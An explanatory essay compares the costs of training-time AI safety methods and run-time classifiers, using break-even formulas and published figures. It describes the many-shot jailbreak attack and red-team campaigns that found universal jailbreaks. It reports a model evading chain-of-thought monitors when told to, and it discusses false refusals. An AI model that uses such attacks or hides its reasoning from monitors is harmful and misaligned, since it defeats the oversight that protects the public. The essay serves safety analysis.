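# Training Costs and Per-Query Costs in the Adoption of AI Safety Methods

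## What training and serving a model cost, and where safety adds to the bill

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question a few letters at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell access to these programs through chat products or through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. A model that can explain high-school chemistry may also be able to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so developers add safety methods that lower the chance of a harmful answer. These methods add costs at different times, some during training and some with each query.

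A *training-time method* changes the model before release, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer pays for it mostly in advance. A *run-time safeguard* is a check that runs while people use the model. It uses computing power on every query it covers, so the developer keeps paying for it as long as customers send queries.

### Training and serving

A model consists of numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word well. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs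 a million billion operations per second for a day. The developer pays for pretraining before the model has any customers, and the cost does not depend on how many questions the model later answers.

Serving, also called inference, is the work of answering those questions. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) describes the two phases that follow. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in memory. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reusing the stored results so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Each new token still needs another pass through the network, so an answer of 600 tokens takes about 600 passes.

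DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.55 per million prompt tokens and $2.19 per million answer tokens for its R1 model, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer cost the customer about a sixth of a cent, two thirds of it for the answer. When many requests open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can reuse stored results and skip prefill for that text. *Tutti* (2026), a paper on this kind of caching, reports savings of up to about 90% of the cost per token. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million cached prompt tokens.

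The same account puts the cost of serving DeepSeek's two main models at $87,072 a day, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, which is equivalent to 1,814 chips running around the clock. This cost recurs daily, and if traffic doubled, the company would need about twice as many chips. The increase might not be exactly double, since a half-idle machine rents for the same price as a busy one. Had DeepSeek billed every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027 a day, more than six times its cost. Actual revenue was lower because some services were free and others cheaper, but the gap is a reason for caution when estimating costs from list prices.

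The two phases also cause two kinds of delay. *Time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) explains that it is the main measure of prefill performance, so long prompts tend to lengthen it. *Time per token* is the gap between one token and the next during decode. If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 0.03 seconds, a 600-token answer is complete after about 18 seconds, but most products show the text as it arrives, so the user can start reading after half a second. A safety check can lengthen either delay, depending on where in the process it runs.

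### The bill in symbols

To compare the two kinds of safety method, let *c* be the serving cost, which is the average cost of answering one query, and let *Q* be the number of queries the model answers while it is in service. Let *F* be the cost of the safety training, a fixed cost that the developer pays once however much people use the model. Let *o* be the overhead, which is the cost of the extra computing a safeguard needs, as a share of the serving cost. Pretraining costs the same either way, so it is left out.

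With a training-time method the developer pays

*F* + *cQ*,

and with a run-time safeguard

*cQ* + *ocQ* = (1 + *o*)*cQ*.

Safety adds *F* to the bill in the first case and *ocQ* in the second, or *F*/*Q* and *oc* per query. *F*/*Q* shrinks as traffic grows because the fixed cost is spread over more queries, which accountants call *amortization*. Safety training that costs $5 million adds 5 cents to each query if the model answers 100 million of them, and a twentieth of a cent if it answers 10 billion. A safeguard with an overhead of 20% on a one-cent query adds a fifth of a cent per query at any volume. The two bills are equal when *Q* = *F*/(*oc*).

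If a safeguard runs on only some queries, *o* is its average overhead across all queries. For example, a check that costs half as much as the answer but runs on one query in ten has an overhead of 5%. Real methods also mix fixed and per-query costs. Building a run-time safeguard is a fixed cost, and safety training can change *c*, for example if the trained model writes longer answers. A developer that uses both safety training and a run-time safeguard pays *F* + (1 + *o*)*cQ*.

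### Preference training and a pair of classifiers

The standard example of a training-time method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences among its answers. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and hired about 40 contractors to do so. First, the contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights towards higher scores.

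At the largest size, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final step took 60, together about 1.8% of the computing used for pretraining. These figures cover only the computing for the two training runs, not the contractors or researchers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the work, later made a "pretty rough" guess that the whole effort cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Either way, the expense falls under *F*. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, so generating a token with a model of a given size takes the same amount of computing before and after the training.

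InstructGPT is an early case, though an imperfect one for safety in the narrow sense, because its training aimed mainly at making the model follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the model usually did so even when the result could be harmful, but noted that the same technique could train a model to refuse.

The usual run-time safeguard is a *classifier*, a model that labels text as acceptable or harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving out chemical-weapons information. One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the main model generates it, updates its estimate of harm at every token, and stops the answer when that estimate crosses a threshold. This lets the user see text as it arrives, which the team treated as a requirement, along with a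 short time to first token. In automated tests with disguised harmful requests, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with its safety training alone.

Sharma and colleagues put the overhead at 23.7%, so *o* = 0.237. They estimated this from prices rather than measuring it on running machines. They took 1,000 exchanges from Claude's real traffic, counted the tokens each model would have to process, and multiplied by Anthropic's public API prices for the large model that answers and the smaller one that checks. If Anthropic's profit margin differs between the two models, the true overhead differs from this estimate. The average exchange had about 19,323 tokens of input and only 607 of output, presumably because a chat carries its earlier turns and attached documents. Input therefore makes up 97% of the tokens the classifiers process, and most of the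 overhead comes from processing long prompts a second time with a cheaper model. Developers have since looked for ways to avoid this. These include probes, which are very small classifiers that use the internal activations the main model has already computed, and cascades, which run a cheap check on every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a more expensive check.

Classifiers also have fixed costs. The Anthropic team had to generate training data and train the classifiers, and it paid outside testers $95,000 in a contest to break an earlier prototype.

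*o* also leaves out the cost of *false refusals*, in which the model or a safeguard blocks a harmless request. The user loses an answer, and the company may lose a customer. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the improvement over the prototype is clear. Training can also cause false refusals if it makes a model too cautious.

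### The alignment tax

Researchers discussed the added burden of safety before they had many measurements of it. In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to do what people intend. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that building an aligned system would take longer than building an unaligned one, because it needs extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest methods. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like a person's. Yudkowsky proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time or two years more, whichever was less, than a reckless one with the same ideas and computers.

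The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the talk online that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), where a fellow researcher, Rohin Shah, described the tax in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety". Christiano also distinguished two responses, which the LessWrong forum's entry on the term summarises. Companies and governments can become willing to pay the tax, or researchers can make it smaller. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to skip alignment, to the loss of all the system's usefulness.

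Later writers used the phrase for different costs. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the loss of ability that their training caused. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing the original pretraining text back into the training. In his post, Leike sorts the meanings into three taxes.

A *performance tax* is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computing the aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned one. If it must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike calls the tax 40%, but it should be 30%, since those tasks already used one answer each. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the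 model, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. Leike thought most of it did not depend on the model's size. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a version fit for release, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by the time he wrote.

The cost of RLHF fits easily into Leike's scheme as a development tax with some performance tax. The running cost of a classifier is harder to place, because Leike uses compute per query only to measure lost performance. A classifier that reads every exchange may add nearly a quarter to the cost of producing the model's answers without making them any worse. The performance tax could be stretched to cover this, and Leike leans that way when he treats a 10% performance tax as equivalent to being 10% more expensive than one's competitors, but he gives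 the cost no category of its own. False refusals fit better under performance. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

An older classification, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), compares an aligned system with its unaligned rivals in three ways. The system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive if it can be ready about as soon. Which of these matters depends on the kind of competition. If the first very capable system quickly becomes unbeatable, a project that is twice as good and half the price but 100 days late still loses. Lateness hardly matters if AI spreads through the economy over decades, because price and quality then decide which systems become common.

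This definition includes the cost of each query, but "build and/or operate" groups it with the cost of development. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also uses a single item for the increased expense of developing and deploying an aligned system. A single total may be enough for Kokotajlo's question of which system wins, but it hides the difference between *F* and *ocQ*. Two safety methods that add the same amount to this year's bill count as equally cost-competitive, even if one adds a fixed cost and the other a cost per query. If traffic doubled next year, the first would cost half as much per query and the second would cost the same per query as it does now.

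## The case for building safety in during training

The main argument for spending most of a safety budget on training is that every later query benefits at no extra cost. Training also applies to all queries, whereas a developer who pays for each check has a reason to check only some of them and must then guess which are dangerous.

A trained refusal is also part of the model's normal answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for a separate check. The effects of the training are stored in the weights, so if a developer publishes the weights, others who run the model get the safety training too.

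### The break-even point

Safety training adds *F* to the developer's bill and a run-time safeguard adds *ocQ*, so training is the cheaper choice once *ocQ* exceeds *F*. Dividing by *oc* gives the traffic at which that happens:

*Q\** = *F* / (*o* × *c*).

A safeguard that costs a tenth as much per query therefore needs ten times the traffic before training becomes cheaper. If the safeguard also has a fixed cost, that cost is subtracted from *F*, and training breaks even with less traffic.

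Suppose, hypothetically, that safety training costs $5 million and answering a query costs one cent. Anthropic estimated a 23.7% overhead for its 2025 classifiers and reports roughly 1% for a newer design. At 23.7%, the safeguard adds 0.237 cents to each query, so training becomes cheaper after about 2.1 billion queries. At 1%, it adds 0.01 cents, and the break-even point is 50 billion queries.

ChatGPT would pass both marks quickly. Its users were sending more than three billion messages a day in August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. At that rate, it takes about 17 hours to reach 2.1 billion messages and 17 days to reach 50 billion. Daily messages have probably increased since then, because weekly users have grown from about 700 million to more than 1.2 billion, a figure OpenAI announced at its 2026 developer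 conference, according to Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* If each user sends as many messages as before, that is around five billion a day.

At three billion one-cent queries a day, a safeguard that adds 1% to the cost of each query would cost about $110 million a year, and one that adds 23.7% would cost about $2.6 billion, while the cost of training would remain $5 million.

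The assumptions in this example favor training in two ways. A ChatGPT message may well cost less than a cent, and at a tenth of a cent, training would take ten times as long to break even against either safeguard. ChatGPT also runs on several models, and each needs safety training. If ten models shared the traffic equally and each needed its own $5 million of training, each would take about a week to break even against the 23.7% safeguard and five and a half months against the 1% safeguard. After five and a half months, the developer may already be preparing a replacement.

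By contrast, a small product that answers 10,000 queries a day would need nearly 600 years to reach 2.1 billion.

### How large the fixed cost is

The best-known evidence that *F* can be small is InstructGPT, whose training took about 1.8% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. Most of that went on the final step, in which Ouyang and colleagues also did extra work to recover lost abilities. The figure therefore includes some of the computing needed for that recovery.

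The 1.8% figure is out of date. Developers have since added long reinforcement-learning runs that teach models to reason, so training after pretraining, or *post-training*, probably takes a larger share of computing than it did. They rarely publish the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The last figure doesn't separate pretraining from post-training or show how much went to safety training.

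The serving figure can still be used to find the break-even cost of training. For a known serving bill *cQ* and a safeguard with overhead *o*, training is cheaper if it costs less than *o* × *cQ*. On $2.38 billion of serving, a 23.7% overhead comes to about $560 million in six months, and a 1% overhead to about $24 million. If safety training took 1.8% of Anthropic's training and research item, using the InstructGPT ratio for lack of a better one, it would cost about $107 million. That is roughly a fifth of the cost of the safeguard with 23.7% overhead and more than four times the cost of the one with 1% overhead.

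This calculation is rough, because the serving bill probably includes some safeguards already and the training item includes much besides pretraining. But it suggests that, even for a large developer, training is clearly cheaper only when the alternative safeguards cost well over 1%.

Someone who favours training could reply that 1.8% is too high, because *F* should count only the extra spending that safety causes. A developer already using reinforcement learning to make its model useful can add safety prompts to the mix, or change how it grades the answers, without paying for a separate training run. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, lists alignment improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Neither is a separate stage with its own cost, although researchers still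 have to design and test the changes.

### Turning a per-query cost into a training cost

Some training-time methods build into the model what a run-time method would do on every query, so the developer pays for it in advance. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for comparing methods that learn from human feedback, includes a run-time method called *best-of-n sampling*, which does not change the model's weights. The model writes *n* answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the best one. It worked best at about 16 answers, so each query costs about 16 times as much, an overhead of 1,500%. With the invented inputs above, $5 million of training that replaced this sampling would pay for itself after 33 million queries.

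Preference training took little compute by comparison. The algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT reached peak performance in under two hours on a machine with eight A100 chips. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model, took under three hours on four A100s.

AlpacaFarm also tested a hybrid method, Expert Iteration. The developer runs best-of-16 on a set of training prompts, keeps the winning answers, and trains the model to produce similar answers directly. The sixteenfold cost then applies only to the training prompts. The experiments were about helpfulness, but the same method works for safety.

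*Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for its reasoning models, is a current example. These models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before they answer. The simplest way to make such a model follow a safety policy is to put the policy in the prompt, where the model can consult it. Deliberative alignment starts there and then removes the need for it, as follows:

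1. OpenAI takes a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety.
2. It gives the model a set of difficult requests, together with the written policy that covers each one. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model has to learn both the content of the policy and the habit of consulting it.
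5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests and the grader scores the answers against the policy. The grader doesn't see the chain of thought at this stage, because rewarding particular reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing.

Nobody has to write example answers by hand, which removes some of the labour InstructGPT needed. The developer also avoids sending the policy with every query. At the $0.14 per million that DeepSeek charged for cached prompt tokens, including a 5,000-token policy would cost 0.07 cents a query, or about $2.1 million a day on three billion queries. A developer's own cost would be lower than the list price, but the saving would recur every day without repeating the training. The saving is partial because the model still uses tokens to reason about the policy when a request calls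 for it.

Training can even lower the cost of serving a model. Jan Leike notes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A developer that can satisfy customers with a model less than a hundredth of the size saves far more on serving than it spent on training. However, this evidence concerns training models to follow instructions, and Leike warns that the comparison leaves out safety restrictions, which might make a model less useful.

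### A small case with published figures

For *many-shot jailbreaking*, measured inputs can replace the invented ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. In the many-shot version, the attacker fills the prompt with dozens of made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. Models tend to continue the pattern by answering it.

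*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compares six defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Two of them, MTSA and MUSE, retrain the model on multi-turn attacks, using RLHF and DPO respectively. The other four work at run time. In-Context Defense (ICD) adds ten examples of safe behaviour to the prompt. A perplexity filter makes an extra pass through the prompt to measure how improbable the text is, on the theory that attacks look odd. Goal Prioritization generates five candidate answers and ranks them. SafeEnd, the paper's own method, follows the user's question with a single example in which someone asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

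The table gives the time each defence takes, the average share of attacks that succeeded across eight combinations of attack and test set, and the number of queries after which the defence has taken more time than MTSA's 5.5 hours of training. ICD, for example, adds 0.3 seconds to each query, so it reaches 5.5 hours (19,800 seconds) after 66,000 queries.

| Defence | Extra time | Attacks that succeed | Queries before MTSA is cheaper |
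|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 76.7% | |
| MTSA (training) | 5.5 hours, once | 33.3% | |
| MUSE (training) | 4.2 hours, once | 30.3% | |
| SafeEnd | 0.05 seconds per query | under 3% | 396,000 |
| ICD | 0.3 seconds per query | 66.5% | 66,000 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9 seconds per query | 68.3% | 22,000 |
| Goal Prioritization | 7.5 seconds per query | 63.6% | 2,640 |

The break-even numbers are tiny next to the traffic of a popular product, but they are probably too low. Chen and colleagues don't state what hardware they used to measure the training times or the query delays, so an hour of training and an hour of answering may not cost the same. If training ran on eight chips, the number in the AlpacaFarm machine, and each query ran on one, the break-even point against ICD would be 528,000 queries. A server also handles many queries at once, so 0.3 seconds of delay may take much less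 than 0.3 seconds of machine time. The researchers timed the defences on prompts with 64 fake exchanges, and a filter that has to reread the whole prompt would finish sooner on an ordinary one. The training hours also leave out the work of building the training data.

All these corrections raise the number. Even if the true figure were five million queries, ChatGPT would reach it in a couple of minutes. A clinic whose assistant answers 200 questions a day would need nearly 70 years to reach five million, and almost a year to reach even the uncorrected 66,000.

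### Unequal protection

The break-even formula assumes that both methods protect equally well, but the methods in the table do not. The difference strengthens the case for training over the three older run-time defences. MTSA and MUSE more than halved the attack success rate, while ICD, the filter and Goal Prioritization reduced it by 8 to 13 percentage points. A developer choosing between MUSE and ICD would get more protection with MUSE and, past a modest number of queries, pay less for it.

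The case for training is harder to make against SafeEnd, which stopped nearly all the attacks while adding a twentieth of a second per query. It also did less damage to the model's other abilities than MTSA and MUSE did. The model's average score on seven tests of general and long-document ability was 33.9 before any defence, 31.3 with MTSA, 32.1 with MUSE and 33.6 with SafeEnd. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 9% to 28% in one test of over-caution, while SafeEnd left it at about 9%. The loss of quality from training affects every query, and *F* doesn't include it.

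This result warrants some caution because Chen and colleagues invented the winning method, and they call for tests against more adaptive attackers. An attacker who knew about the added example could look for a prompt that neutralises it.

SafeEnd also depends on earlier safety training. According to the researchers, this training teaches a model to represent many kinds of harmful questions in a similar way internally, which leads it to refuse them. The fake exchanges gradually shift the model's representation of a question away from this pattern, and the added example shifts it back. If this is right, the example would have little to restore in a model that had never learned to refuse, and SafeEnd is cheap partly because someone had already paid for the training. Chen and colleagues say it may not replace training where a developer needs stronger guarantees.

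Anthropic's classifier tests are consistent with the SafeEnd result, since the classifiers stopped most of the disguised requests that safety training alone had let through. The comparison shows that Anthropic's existing safety training was no substitute for the classifiers, but it doesn't show what more training could have achieved.

The formula can take such differences into account. Suppose the trained model lets through more harm than the safeguarded one, and the difference costs *d* dollars per query on average. Training then saves *oc* − *d* on each query instead of *oc*, and the break-even traffic becomes

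*Q\** = *F* / (*oc* − *d*).

With a 1% overhead on a one-cent query, *oc* is a hundredth of a cent. If training let through one extra harmful answer per million queries, each doing $100 of damage, the damage would cancel the saving, and training would never pay for itself at any level of traffic. If training protects better, *d* is negative and the break-even point comes sooner. High traffic is an argument for training only when the two methods are close in quality, because traffic multiplies a gap in protection as well as a saving.

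### When the weights leave the developer's servers

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's run-time safeguards, since a classifier on Meta's servers can't check a conversation on another computer. The developer can publish a classifier too, but the person running the model decides whether to use it and would have to pay for the extra computing, so someone who wants harmful answers will leave it off.

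Safety training is part of the weights, so the model refuses by default wherever it runs. When the weights are published, other people pay to serve the model, and the safety training costs the developer nothing further. The choice between *F* and *ocQ* largely disappears in this case, because the developer can pay the training cost *F* but has no reliable way to make others pay the per-query cost of a safeguard. The same applies if someone steals the weights of a model the developer meant to keep private.

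However, anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove this protection. Researchers have removed refusals from open models with short training runs on small sets of harmful examples. Built-in safety is therefore much more effective when ordinary users run a published model unmodified than against a determined attacker with some technical skill. In both cases, it still offers more protection than a classifier on the developer's servers.

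Training-time methods also require access to the weights, so a company that builds a product on another firm's API can't retrain the model. Chen and colleagues could test MTSA and MUSE only on the two models with public weights, and had to rely on run-time defences for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) start from the same restriction in *Safety Context Injection* and add that training-time methods can be expensive to update as new attacks appear. The case for training therefore applies mainly to developers, who own the weights and can spread the cost over all users' queries.

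### Training as the primary lever

OpenAI came close to endorsing this view when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company wrote that it views "model alignment as the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. This claim does not extend to people misusing a model, for which OpenAI describes training alongside other protections.

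OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that new training techniques made Astra much harder to jailbreak, and that Astra handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when an account has been flagged as high risk. This builds the adjustment into the weights, though something outside the model still has to flag the account. OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, and most of them compare Astra with Sol, so they don't separate the effect of the safety training from other differences between the two models.

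OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. If more capable models get better at this, a run-time check that reads the model's reasoning will catch less, and safety will depend more on training models not to misbehave. But the same ability makes it harder to find out whether the training worked, because a model that can hide its reasoning from a monitor can also hide it from an evaluator.

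OpenAI supplemented training, its primary safety method, with misalignment monitoring of all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web. It says the monitoring has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot calculate how much traffic would make further training cheaper.

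## The case for checks while the model runs

Safety training adds almost nothing to the cost of a query, but it doesn't reliably stop people who work at getting around it. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for adding run-time safeguards. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write that current techniques for training a model to reject harmful requests are "not robust enough". If so, a break-even calculation that favours training compares two methods that do different jobs. A developer can also update a check without retraining the model it protects, and engineers have already cut the cost of such checks to a small fraction of what it was.

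### What training leaves open

Anthropic has published the clearest evidence. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded against a model with only safety training, and adding a pair of classifiers reduced that to 4.4%.

The 86% figure describes what happens when somebody picks the attack to suit the target, which is the relevant case for weapons. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, and the team dropped any that failed even against a model without safety training, so the figure does not measure how often safety training fails in everyday use.

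For a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that outside testers had sent to an earlier prototype and replayed them against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this to about 14%, adding a classifier on the input lowered it to 2%, and adding classifiers on both input and output lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the testers had altered many questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the harmful answer. The testers were also trying to avoid the model's trained refusals, so safety training would look better on cruder requests.

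Attackers can beat classifiers too. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a domain. The conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week.

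Sharma and colleagues argue that imperfect protection can still be very valuable. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so he needs reliable and detailed help with almost every step. The most successful tester of the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such help at each step, his chance of getting it for every step of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps, it is about 0.004%.

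The researchers call this model illustrative, and its weak point is that it assumes the steps are independent. An attack that works on one question often works on the next. With a universal jailbreak, the chance of success stays high however many steps there are, which is why Anthropic concentrates its testing on universal jailbreaks and treats other successful attacks as less serious. In a 2026 statement about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible for any developer.

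### Changing the check instead of the model

New attacks appear after a model's release, and so do new worries about what it can do. To address them, a developer that relies on training has to retrain the model and repeat its release tests, while a developer that uses a classifier can update the classifier instead.

Anthropic's classifiers learn from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these, another model adds simulated attacks, and the team mixes in harmless queries so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag everything. The team then trains a fairly small language model to sort the examples. To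 cover a new kind of harm, it edits the rules and runs the process again.

Fable 5 shows how long this takes in practice. Anthropic judged the model capable enough in biology to help someone build a weapon, and launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In its tests, the update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The update arrived in early August. Users had regained access to the model about five weeks earlier, on July 1, after a suspension over US export controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

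Anthropic says that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. In Leike's terms, the classifier lowered the time-to-deployment tax. Anthropic could release the model with a crude classifier and improve the classifier later, whereas a developer that relied on training would need to get the model's refusals right by the day of release or train a new version. The evidence comes only from Anthropic, which reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content but doesn't say how much more of that content now gets through.

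OpenAI can change its internal check, Safety Reasoner, faster still. Safety Reasoner is a reasoning model that receives the written safety policy along with the text to judge, works through how the policy applies, and gives a verdict, so OpenAI can change the policy by editing a document. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a version with public weights, says the company can update its policies in less time than retraining a classifier would take.

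This reverses the trade-off in deliberative alignment, since OpenAI uses computing to process the policy with every text it judges and in return can change the policy at will. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for Safety Reasoner, then relaxes the policies as it learns the real risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. If the other 84% all went to serving, the overhead was about 19%, close to that of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, so a developer with time to train one may get better protection at lower cost.

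A developer can also set a check differently for different customers, which is hard to do with one set of weights. Through a verification programme, Anthropic gives life-science professionals access to its models with more permissive biology safeguards, and security researchers can apply for a similar arrangement for cybersecurity work on its Opus models. A model trained to refuse virology questions would also refuse vaccine researchers, unless it could recognise who was asking.

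The company has extended its checks in this piecemeal way. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for cyber misuse because the model had become good at finding security flaws in software. By that autumn, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers ran on every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. They covered offensive hacking, biology, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. They also checked everything the model read, including files and web search results, so they screened much more text than users typed.

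### Reading the whole exchange

A safeguard that processes so much text has to be cheap. The prototype that outside testers attacked in 2024 was expensive to run because Anthropic had built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting. Kramár and colleagues note that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of serving.

The 2025 version reduced its overhead to 23.7% mainly by using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sharma and colleagues compared it with three alternatives that were cheaper to build, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the classifier using only written instructions and examples. All three cost more to run and refused more harmless requests. Training the classifier added a fixed cost but lowered the cost per query, the same trade-off that favours safety training in the main model.

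Shrinking the classifier further would weaken protection. Among classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. A developer with a single classifier therefore has to choose between lower cost and better protection.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which largely avoids this choice. The researchers developed it in several steps and tested each one with human attackers. They started by rebuilding the earlier design, with an input classifier based on Haiku and a smaller model on the output, and set its compute use at 100. The other compute figures below are relative to this baseline, not to the 2024 prototype or the compute used to run Claude.

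More testing had shown a weakness in that design. Each classifier judged its part of the conversation separately, but an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful next to the question that prompted it. The team therefore replaced the pair with one *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the main model writes it. The classifier stores its intermediate results for the prompt, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch.

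The team measured protection by counting *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. But computing cost rose from 100 to 150 because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers as well as the questions.

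### Two stages

The next step was a cascade, with a light classifier in front of a more accurate and expensive one. Let *c₁* be the cost of the first check on one exchange, *c₂* the cost of the second, and *p* the share of exchanges that go on to the second. Every exchange costs *c₁*, and a share *p* of them costs *c₂* as well, so the average is

*c₁* + *p* × *c₂*.

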